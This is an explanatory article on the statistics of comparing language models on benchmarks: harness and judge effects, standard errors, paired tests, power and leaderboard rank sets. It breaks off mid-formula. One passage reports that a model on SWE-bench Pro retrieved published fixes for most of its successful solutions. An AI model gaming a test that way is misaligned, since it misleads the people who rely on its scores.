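The harness used to run a test can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model scores 100% on a reasoning test with a harness adapted to it but 70% with the standard harness, and a rival scores 79% with the standard harness. A reader who compared the 100% with the 79% would think the first model was 21 points ahead, but it is 9 points behind when both use the standard harness.

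The first model's score in the standard set-up is fairer for comparing models, while its score in the adapted one shows what it can do with suitable software built around it. But a buyer willing to build that software would also need to know how well the rival does with the same help.

Scores on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on the command line, can change with the harness. On the list that Snorkel AI published, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.1% with a neutral harness called Terminus 2. When each model used its own maker's harness, Gemini 3 Pro fell to 65.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 rose to 68.9%. The list gives margins of error of about 2.7 points for these scores, so Claude's rise could be chance, but Gemini's 8-point fall is unlikely to be. The harness made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

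No harness is best for every model. Podivilov and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher in their own company's harness than in Anthropic's Claude Code (81.5 against 76.2), while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower (58.2 against 63.6). Haiku's file edits succeeded 93% of the time in Claude Code and 66% of the time in the other harness, perhaps because its training had made it familiar with Claude Code's tools. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the gain from switching to a larger model in the same family was more than twice as large with one agent as with either of the other two.

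Scores also depend on what testers let a model look up. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own coding model, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the published fix, instead of working one out, in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor hid the project's history and restricted internet access, that model's score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model dropped from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 19. It's reasonable for a model to look things up, but it won't find a published fix for a buyer's new bugs.

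### Computing resources, time limits and providers

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores under six allowances of computing resources. Scores were 6 points higher with the largest allowance than with the smallest, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The scores of many leading models differ by less than that.

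Giving agents up to about three times the resources the tasks specified mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the quality of their work. The rate of such failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, while scores rose by no more than chance could explain. Beyond that level, agents began to solve tasks they had failed before. Crashes caused by a tight memory limit are a fault in the test, but the gains from more generous limits are real improvements that a buyer can also get by paying for larger machines.

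Benchmark makers have responded by changing the tasks. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench has new time, processor and memory limits, set using Anthropic's method, and produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Version 2.1 had already changed 28 tasks, and Snorkel AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 12.1 points higher on it than on version 2.0. A reader comparing one model's score on version 2.0 with another's on version 2.1 could easily mistake the effect of those repairs for a difference in ability.

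When a test has a time limit, a model's score depends on its speed as well as its skill. In the tests by Podivilov and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 64.8 points and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 64.1. Pro followed instructions more closely, but Flash generated text more than twice as fast and finished more of its work in the time available. Pro might have outscored Flash with a longer limit, though the shorter limit could be more realistic for a firm whose customers are waiting for a reply.

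Some tasks may not run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI left out 23 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 70% of the remaining 477 could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved.

A model's score can also depend on which company runs it. Podivilov and colleagues tested the open-weight model GLM-5.1 on their own machines, where it averaged 67.3 points, and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various providers, where it scored 60.6. That gap is about seven times the standard deviation between identical runs. Kimi K2.6 came last in their ranking with 28.1 points, but reviews of its attempts traced most of its failed tool calls to an error in how OpenRouter handled the model's requests. The low score was a good reason to be wary of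 using Kimi K2.6 through OpenRouter at that time, but it was poor evidence about the model itself.

### Errors that more questions do not reduce

Simple programs can't grade open-ended answers, so many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and each then graded all the answers from 1 to 10. The Qwen judge's average grades for the five models ranged from 7.87 to 8.02, while the Claude judge's ranged from 5.99 to 8.68. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. The Qwen model tied for first in its own grading but came last when the grades from all five judges were averaged.

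A judge that is equally strict with every model shifts only the level of the scores, while one that favours some models can change their order. Asking more questions corrects neither problem, because the judge's bias affects every grade. If a judge gives one model's answers half a point too much on average, that model's score will be about half a point too high whether the test has 80 questions or 80,000. With one judge and one answer per question, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in a model's MT-Bench score.

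Messing extends this reasoning to every part of the test under the name "total evaluation error". A simplified version of the formula, which leaves out temperature, is:

Var(score) = σ²_q/N + σ²_p/V + σ²_j/M + σ²_qp/(NV) + σ²_qj/(NM) + σ²_pj/(VM) + σ²_r/(NVMR)

N is the number of questions, V the number of prompt wordings, M the number of judges and R the number of repeats. The first three terms are the variation between questions, between prompts and between judges. The next three cover combinations, such as judges disagreeing about particular questions, and the last is the noise between identical repeats. Adding questions shrinks every term that involves questions or repeats, but not σ²_p/V, σ²_j/M or σ²_pj/(VM). The score therefore approaches the value for the particular prompts and judges used, which may be far from the average over other reasonable choices.

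Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right, and its true score would typically vary by 1 point between prompts and by 2 points between judges. If the combined terms and the repeat noise are negligible, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Questions | Prompts | Judges | Standard error counting questions only | Standard error counting prompts and judges too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
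| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Using ten times as many questions reduces the full error only from 3.0 to 2.3 points. Using three prompts and three judges with the original 500 questions reduces it nearly as much. The usual calculation, which considers only the questions, also becomes more misleading as the test grows. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. With 2,000 comparisons, intervals that should have contained the average over three judges and five prompts 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time.

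The largest source of error differs between benchmarks. Messing analysed 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judges. The judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, their disagreements over particular answers for another 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more prompts and repeats until the test cost 120 times as much would cut it by only another 5%. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Adding questions would therefore make MMLU scores considerably more precise but would help much less on AILuminate.

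Messing treats harnesses the same way as prompts. In 22,198 Terminal-Bench 2.0 trials of 17 models in six harnesses, the effect of a harness varied between models with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's margins of error include only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. With those margins, the intervals of four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models do not overlap. Once Messing included the variation between harnesses, the intervals of all 16 pairs overlapped.

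Whether all this variation counts as error depends on what the buyer wants to know. A firm that has already decided to use Claude Code needs scores from that harness, not an average over six, so the wider margins overstate the uncertainty. They are appropriate for a buyer who hasn't yet chosen a harness, or for the claim that one model is better than another in general. The same applies to prompts, since the support firm will write one set of instructions and keep it. Variation between judges still counts as error, because the firm's customers won't grade replies the way any particular LLM judge does.

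An evaluation can use several judges without collecting more grades. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges, so that each answer still gets one grade but every judge grades an equal share. The judges' average leanings then cancel out. In repeated samples from their MT-Bench data with five grades per question, a single judge's top model differed from the full panel's 51% of the time, compared with 20% under rotation. On a second benchmark, about mental-health support, the top model differed 20% of the time with a single judge and never with rotation. Rotation can't remove a preference that all the judges share, such as a liking for long answers, because the panel's average contains it too.

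### Judge noise that averages out

A single judge also sometimes gives different verdicts when it grades the same answers twice, and this kind of error does shrink with more questions. Ayyagari had four judges compare the answers of ten models with those of a fixed reference model. Each judge graded the same stored answers ten times at temperature 0. Any two runs of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave different verdicts about 5% of the time. Most verdicts never changed, but on the 12.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons where the verdict changed at least once, two runs differed about 40% of the time.

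The ranking hardly changed. The same model came first in all ten runs, the same models made up the top three and top five, and no model switched between beating the reference and losing to it. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so most of the random changes in verdicts cancel out. A 5% disagreement rate moves a model's overall win rate by only about 0.7 percentage points from run to run. The models that did change places were nearly tied. On another benchmark, two Llama models with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% swapped places in four of the ten runs.

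A ranking's stability depends as much on the gaps between the models as on the noise, so a low rate of self-contradiction doesn't guarantee a stable ranking when the models are close. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contradicted itself on Arena-Hard about as often as Gemini did (5.2%), yet the top three in its ranking changed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself only 0.13% of the time, but its top five still changed in at least 36% of pairs because two models were almost exactly level around fifth place.

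These results don't conflict with those of Messing or Zhu and colleagues, because Ayyagari's re-runs measured how well a judge agreed with itself, and a judge can repeat the same bias in every run. Different judges disagreed with each other much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put about 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, although the test had cut off some long answers, which may have increased the disagreement. Of 15 orderings that Ayyagari expected in advance, 12 held in every run of the main judge, but only 8 in every run of every judge. Podivilov and colleagues saw a milder effect when they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judge comparisons between the two models. The judges chose different winners in 23% of comparisons, usually each favouring its own family, but both preferred GPT-5.5 overall.

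A tester who can run only a few extra grading passes will therefore usually learn more from a second judge than from re-running the first. Neither would separate the models with the closest scores. With the main judge, six of the nine adjacent pairs in Ayyagari's Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate, and the count was still six after Ayyagari removed the judge's run-to-run noise from the calculation. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from which 500 prompts were used.

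## How to tell whether a gap between two models is real

The benchmark's makers could have chosen 500 other equally suitable tasks. A might have led B by 1 point or 6 points on those tasks, or B might have led. To judge whether the 3-point gap is real, the support firm has to estimate how much of it could come from chance, both in which tasks the makers chose and in how each model happened to answer them.

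### Why the questions count as a sample

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the basic method for language models, borrowing from the way other sciences analyse experiments. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. The model's true score is its average over the whole supply, and its benchmark score is an estimate of that average. The standard error is the typical distance between the two that chance alone would produce:

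SE = √(variance of the question scores / N)

If each answer is either right or wrong and a proportion p are right, the variance is p(1 − p) and the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p) / N), where N is the number of questions. Model A got 71% of 500 questions right, so its standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 500) = 0.0203, or 2.0 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±4.0 points, from 67.0% to 75.0%. If someone drew many sets of 500 questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score.

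*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the conditions for reading a score this way. The questions must be independent of the model, so it can't have trained on them. They must also be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them. Some benchmarks don't meet the second condition because their makers used whatever questions were easy to get. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn, so the real uncertainty can be larger if the selection was skewed.

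### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get most of its questions wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/N²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

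Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts every such pair in both orders. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the error grows. If scores within each group are identical and the groups are the same size, each group counts as a single question. If scores within a group are unrelated, the extra term is about zero.

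Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM tests mathematics in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
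| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

A reader who relied on the ordinary formula would think the DROP score was three times as precise as it is.

When groups are of equal size, a simpler rule is that the ordinary error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested such predictions on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and makes many versions of each by changing details such as the numbers. For the one small model tested, ρ was 0.74, so with ten versions of each problem the rule gives √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. Scores on 100 questions had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the questions came from ten templates and 2.7 points when they came from 100. That ratio, about 3.4, is larger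 than predicted partly because the 100 templates were a large share of all those available, which reduced the variation in the 100-template scores.

Clustering matters less on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. For a typical system, differences between projects account for about 3% of the variance in results, mostly because some projects have harder tasks. Even so, scores on 40 tasks from two projects had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 points for 40 tasks chosen at random.

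Clustered errors are unreliable when there are few groups, because the data provide little evidence of how much groups differ. Qiu calculated 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling whole groups, a method closely related to Miller's formula. With ten templates, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With two software projects, they contained it 53% of the time, and with one project, never. Widening the ordinary interval using a value of ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark, or from a pilot with other questions, raised the figure to at least 93%.

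### Comparing two models question by question

If the firm has only the two published scores, it can combine their standard errors. B's is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 500) = 0.0209, so the error of the gap is:

SE(unpaired) = √(0.0203² + 0.0209²) = 0.0291

The 95% interval is 3.0 ± 5.7 points, or −2.7 to 8.7. This calculation wrongly assumes that each model answered its own set of 500 questions. Both models answered the same ones, so an easy set would have raised both scores without changing the gap much.

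A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models' scores on each task. Both models solved 300 of the tasks, neither solved 105, A alone solved 55 and B alone solved 40. The difference is +1 on the 55 tasks, −1 on the 40 and 0 on the other 405.

1. The average difference is (55 − 40) / 500 = 0.030, the same 3.0 points as before.
2. The variance of the differences is (55 + 40) / 500 − 0.030² = 0.189.
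3. The standard error is √(0.189 / 500) = 0.0194.
4. The 95% interval is 3.0 ± 3.8 points, or from −0.8 to 6.8.

Pairing has cut the margin by a third at no cost, although the interval still includes zero. Miller gives an equivalent formula for a reader who knows the correlation r between the two models' scores:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

In this example r is 0.55. The more the same questions are hard for both models, the more pairing helps. If the questions come in groups, Miller applies the clustered formula to the differences instead of the scores. Clustering may then matter less, since difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out.

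The result depends almost entirely on the tasks where the models disagree. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, use this condition for a significant gap, where b and c are the numbers of tasks that only one of the two models solved:

|b − c| ≥ 1.96 · √(b + c)

With 95 disagreements, A needs to lead by about 19 tasks for the gap to be significant, but it leads by 15. Liu and colleagues ran a related exact test on the 30 highest-scoring entries on SWE-bench Verified, comparing each entry with the next. Neighbouring entries typically disagreed on 61 tasks, but their totals differed by only one, and none of the 29 gaps was significant. Keeping only the 209 tasks on which the top 20 entries differed widened the spread of scores from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still produced no significant gaps, because the paired test already ignored tasks on which both models agreed.

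Most buyers can't run a paired test, because many developers publish only averages. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, so buyers can use the ordinary one instead. For the support firm, this shortcut gives ±4.0 points, close to the ±3.8 from the full calculation. The shortcut works because models of similar ability tend to succeed and fail on similar questions, and it is less reliable for a pair that doesn't.

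### What repeated runs can remove

The variance of 0.189 has two sources. One is that A is truly better than B at some questions and worse at others, so the gap depends on which questions the benchmark contains. The other is that each model might answer the same question differently next time. Miller separates the two, and with R runs of each model the standard error of the gap becomes:

SE = √((question variance + run variance / R) / N)

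Averaging over more runs shrinks only the run variance. Adding questions shrinks both parts.

A single run of each model can't show how the 0.189 divides. Suppose that earlier repeated runs put 0.12 of it down to run noise and 0.069 to differences between questions. If the two models share the run noise equally, each one's score would have a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, which is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified. The firm now runs each model five times:

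1. The run variance falls to 0.12 / 5 = 0.024.
2. For new questions of this kind, both sources count. The standard error is √((0.069 + 0.024) / 500) = 0.0136, which gives ±2.7 points.
3. For these exact 500 questions, only the run noise counts. The standard error is √(0.024 / 500) = 0.0069, which gives ±1.4 points.

If the average gap is still 3.0 points after five runs, the interval is 0.3 to 5.7 for questions of this kind and 1.6 to 4.4 for these exact questions. Both now exclude zero. But the average could easily have moved, because the first run's gap was partly luck.

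| Runs of each model | Margin for questions of this kind | Margin for these exact questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.8 | ±3.0 |
| 2 | ±3.1 | ±2.1 |
| 5 | ±2.7 | ±1.4 |
| 20 | ±2.4 | ±0.7 |
| Unlimited | ±2.3 | 0 |

No number of runs can take the margin for questions of this kind below ±2.3, and five runs already come close to that limit.

Repeats often help more than this. Wang found that run noise in paired comparisons is typically larger than question noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers that to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. So the noise in published comparisons depends partly on the testers' choices, and a tester with per-question results and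 several runs can detect much smaller gaps. Wang's data cover only tests with right and wrong answers, and the calculations don't account for clustering.

A few repeated runs are enough to estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from run noise and how much from differences between questions, but the estimate needs a correction. The average of five answers to a question still contains some run noise, which a simple calculation would count as a difference between questions. In Wang's test on 500 mathematics problems, leaving out the correction produced errors of about 70% in the estimated variance between questions.

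Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated runs. In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The question variance is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The run variance disappears, but the question variance rises to 1/4, so the total for one run is unchanged and repeats can no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar pattern on a test of reasoning about code. Run noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, Miller recommends recording the probability it gives to the correct option, which removes run noise without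 changing the model's behaviour.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

The two margins in the table apply to different quantities, and published scores seldom make clear which one a reader needs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these quantities benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of questions like them.

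The best estimate of both is often the same average, but the uncertainty differs. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In the running example, this would happen if the average gap after five runs were 2.0 points. The interval for the exact 500 questions would be 0.6 to 3.4, so A would almost certainly be better on them. The interval for questions of this kind would be −0.7 to 4.7, so a different 500 might favour B.

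The usual formula, which divides the variance of all the scores by the number of questions, gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy. That interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it allows for the questions changing, and a benchmark's questions are fixed. An interval based only on how much the score varies between runs is too narrow for generalised accuracy, and Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's published intervals for being used this way. On a test of 89 tasks, a score of 70% from a single run has a margin of ±9.5 points for generalised accuracy, and repeated attempts can remove only the part due to run noise.

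Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when the goal is to answer the benchmark's own questions. Wang's examples are a driving theory test with published questions and a list of important open problems in science. Buyers almost never have a fixed set of questions like these, so generalised accuracy is usually the relevant measure.

Keller and colleagues propose estimating it with generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the chance p that model m answers question i correctly follows this equation:

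log(p / (1 − p)) = aₘ − bᵢ

Here aₘ is the AI system's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty. The statistical model is "mixed" because it treats each system's ability as a fixed value to estimate and the question difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve. Once the analyst has estimated that distribution, the system's generalised accuracy is its chance of success averaged over the whole distribution, which also covers questions nobody has written.

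The researchers tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, mixed models gave about the same estimates of generalised accuracy as plain averages, but with the narrowest intervals. Averaging over several trials per question gave wider intervals, and the usual single-average method gave the widest. The gain in precision comes from extra assumptions. If question difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution, or if questions that are hard for one system are easy for the others, the narrow interval may be wrong. Mixed models provide some ways to check these assumptions, which a plain average doesn't.

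It also shows where the variation in results comes from. The tested models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. The logic problems were closer in difficulty, but repeated answers to the same question varied more. A tester who can do extra work should therefore favour adding questions for the table problems and adding runs for the logic problems. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so a tester can't rely on such labels to balance a set of questions.

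### Small tests

The factor of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Companies' own tests often have too few questions for this to be a good approximation. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions using models with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from smaller tests fell further short, and the clustered and paired formulas had the same problem.

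The usual formula clearly fails when a model gets every question right. With 20 correct answers out of 20, p(1 − p) is 0, so the formula gives 100% ± 0, which implies certainty. The Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely and then updates on the results. With S correct answers out of N, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and its middle 95% is the interval. The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model is better than the other, which is easier for a buyer to use than a significance test. That probability depends on the starting assumption, especially when there are few questions.

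For comparing two models on the same right-or-wrong questions with one run each, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary win for each model before applying the paired formula. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap at least 90% of the time in every condition tested, while another method did better on average but sometimes fell to 80%. If two models agree on all 50 questions of a test, the ordinary paired interval is 0 ± 0, but Bonett–Price gives 0 ± 5.3 points. For the support firm's 500 tasks, the ordinary and Bonett–Price intervals both have a margin of ±3.8 points.

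### How many questions a comparison needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real gap of a given size. Miller's formula gives the number of independent questions needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (question variance + run variance / R) / d²

Here d is the smallest gap worth detecting. To detect a 3-point gap between A and B, the firm would need about 1,650 questions with one run of each model, or about 810 with five runs. Miller gets 969 questions from different but plausible figures and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

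With its 500 tasks and one run of each model, the firm would detect a true 3-point lead only about a third of the time. Five runs of each would raise that to about 60%. When power is low, significant gaps also tend to be exaggerated. With one run of each model, the measured gap must be at least 3.8 points to be significant, so if A's true lead is 3 points, every significant result in A's favour overstates that lead.

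Small tests can detect only large differences. Liu and colleagues calculate that a test with 100 questions can reliably detect a gap of about 17 points in an unpaired comparison. That is enough to reject a clearly unsuitable model, but not to choose between close rivals. Smaller gaps become detectable when the models are compared question by question on the same test, or when each model answers each question several times. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

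Given a fixed number of answers to pay for, new questions are a better use of the money than repeats. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves that the error is smallest with one run on as many questions as possible. If the firm could spread its five runs over 2,500 different questions, its margin would be ±1.7 points instead of ±2.7. But someone has to write and check each new question. When that has its own cost, the best number of runs per question is:

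R = √((cost of a question / cost of a run) · (run variance / question variance))

If preparing a question costs 20 times as much as running both models on it once, the firm should run each question about six times. A firm with many past tickets and known outcomes pays much less to prepare each question, so it should run each one fewer times.

### What a significant gap leaves open

A gap is significant at the 5% level when its 95% interval excludes zero. Significance is evidence about which model is ahead, but it doesn't show that the lead is large enough to matter. After five runs, the support firm's interval is 0.3 to 5.7 points, so A's true lead could be anywhere from 3 to 57 extra tasks per thousand.

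With enough questions, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. In *evalci* (2026), Chandrahas compared the published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, five of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were significant, including one of only 1.5 points. Chandrahas had only the average scores and so used an unpaired test. A paired test might have found more significant gaps. Repeating the runs enough times has a similar effect. Wang imagines a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model has a 60% chance of getting each question right and another has a 61% chance. Averaged over enough runs, the gap is clearly significant, but if each model answers every question many times and submits its most common answer, both score 100%.

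A gap that isn't significant also doesn't show that two models are equal. The firm's single-run interval, from −0.8 to 6.8 points, is consistent with either no difference or a lead well worth having. Whether the firm should wait for significance before choosing depends on how bad each mistake would be.

A statistically significant gap on a benchmark may also not appear on other work. All these intervals assume that the questions are a fair sample and that the scores mean what they appear to mean. If A had seen the answers to 15 of the 55 tasks that only it solved, and would have failed them otherwise, the two models would be level at 40 each without that advantage. More runs would not reveal this. They would make the false lead look more certain, because a remembered answer tends to be correct every time. If the firm's tickets differ from the 500 tasks in ways that suit one model better,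 neither the ±1.4 nor the ±2.7 describes the uncertainty about A's lead on those tickets.

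## When a place on a leaderboard is stable

So far the support firm has compared A only with B. A leaderboard also ranks A against every other model listed, and that rank is usually less certain than A's score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analysed the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of 27 February 2026. The top two systems had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, the third had solved 394, and the next three had each solved 384. Solving two more tasks would have raised the third system's score by only 0.4 percentage points but moved it into a tie for first.

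A model's true rank is one plus the number of models whose true scores are higher. Its published rank can be wrong because of luck in its own score or in any close rival's. Chandra and Xie (2025) explain in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* that the usual formulas for error don't help much here, because a rank moves in whole steps and the central limit theorem doesn't apply to it. The ordinary bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing questions and re-ranks the models, also fails when models are tied or nearly tied.

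### How to build a rank set

A rank set is the range of ranks a model could truly hold, given the data, at a stated confidence level. Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm published a way to build one in 2024, with neighbourhoods and countries' school results as their examples. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, adapted it to language models. It starts from the differences between models, because those determine the order:

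1. Estimate the difference between each pair of models and its standard error. If the models answered the same questions, this is the paired standard error.
2. Simulate the errors in all these differences many times. In each simulation, divide every error by its standard error and keep the largest result. The value that 95% of these largest results stay below is the critical value, t.
3. Give each difference the interval (difference ± t × standard error). There is a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true differences at once.
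4. For each model, count the rivals that its intervals show to be better (b) and those they show to be worse (w). In a list of M models, its rank set runs from b + 1 to M − w.

Suppose the firm's leaderboard has ten models. If one of A's rivals is clearly better, five are clearly worse and three are too close to call, A's rank set runs from 2 to 5.

The critical value, t, is larger than the usual 1.96 because every extra comparison adds another chance of a false result. If ten models are equally good, comparing all 45 pairs using 1.96 will make at least one pair look significantly different about 60% of the time. For ten similar models, t is about 2.7 to find only A's rank and about 3.2 if all ten rank sets must be right together. The standard error of A's lead over B was 1.94 points, so the margin on that lead grows from ±3.8 points to ±5.2 for A's rank alone, or ±6.1 for all ten rank sets.

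People often check whether two models' separate score intervals overlap. This is a poor substitute for comparing the models question by question, which can show a clear difference even when the intervals overlap.

### How wide rank sets are in practice

Avelar Menendez and colleagues used about 140,000 votes on Chatbot Arena to calculate 95% rank sets for ten well-known models on each of ten kinds of prompt. On average, a set covered nearly seven of the ten possible ranks. Qwen-Max came first for mathematics, but its set ran from 1 to 7. Only two of the 100 sets contained a single rank, those placing Grok-4 first for prompts that made specific demands and Amazon's Nova-pro last for creativity. The sets are wide partly because each describes only one kind of prompt, for which there is less evidence than for an overall ranking.

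Xu and colleagues ranked the 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified 5,000 times, each time on 268 tasks drawn at random from the 500, with repeats allowed. Drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains avoids the ordinary bootstrap's problem with ties. The two joint leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third system came first in 26.4%. In at least 80% of the draws, each leader ranked between 1st and 6th, and each of the two systems tied for ninth ranked between 5th and 21st.

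The researchers then grouped systems into tiers whose ranges all share at least one rank. The top tier had 13 systems, or 24 when the ranges had to cover 95% of the draws. The smaller samples add some noise, so these ranges may be slightly too wide for the full test. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks they examined had more than one model in the top tier. In a test of airline customer service with 50 tasks, five of the seven models shared the top tier. A similar test for telecoms, with 114 tasks, had one clear leader.

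The width of a rank set also depends on what the analyst treats as the sample. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU using 57 subjects, 100 questions from each and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted every answer as a separate observation, each model had a single possible rank. When they analysed the same scores but treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all the subjects someone might ask about, the sets overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The narrow sets concern benchmark accuracy, while the wider ones are closer to generalised accuracy, which matters more to a buyer whose subject may not be among the 57.

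Many of the differences between middle-ranked models in the first analysis were statistically significant but very small. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing an indifference margin, such as 2 points, and counting one model as better only if its lead is significantly larger than that margin. This makes the sets wider, but the remaining differences are large enough to matter.

Some rankings are much more certain. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) reports rank intervals for a group of mostly small models on four benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, every model had a single possible rank. On GSM8K, only ranks 5 to 7 remained unsettled. On each of the other two benchmarks, only a few pairs of neighbouring ranks remained unsettled, including first and second place.

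### Checking a ranking while results arrive

Ordinary rank sets are valid only if the tester chooses the number of questions in advance and calculates the sets once. In practice, testers often look at the standings as results arrive and stop when the order seems clear. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked the results 200 times during each run. Ordinary sets with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the statistical test used to build them. Their method, which allows for any number of checks, was wrong at least once in 1.6% of runs.

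Their method uses imaginary bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, on each question, stakes a fixed fraction λ of it on A doing better than B:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λZ)

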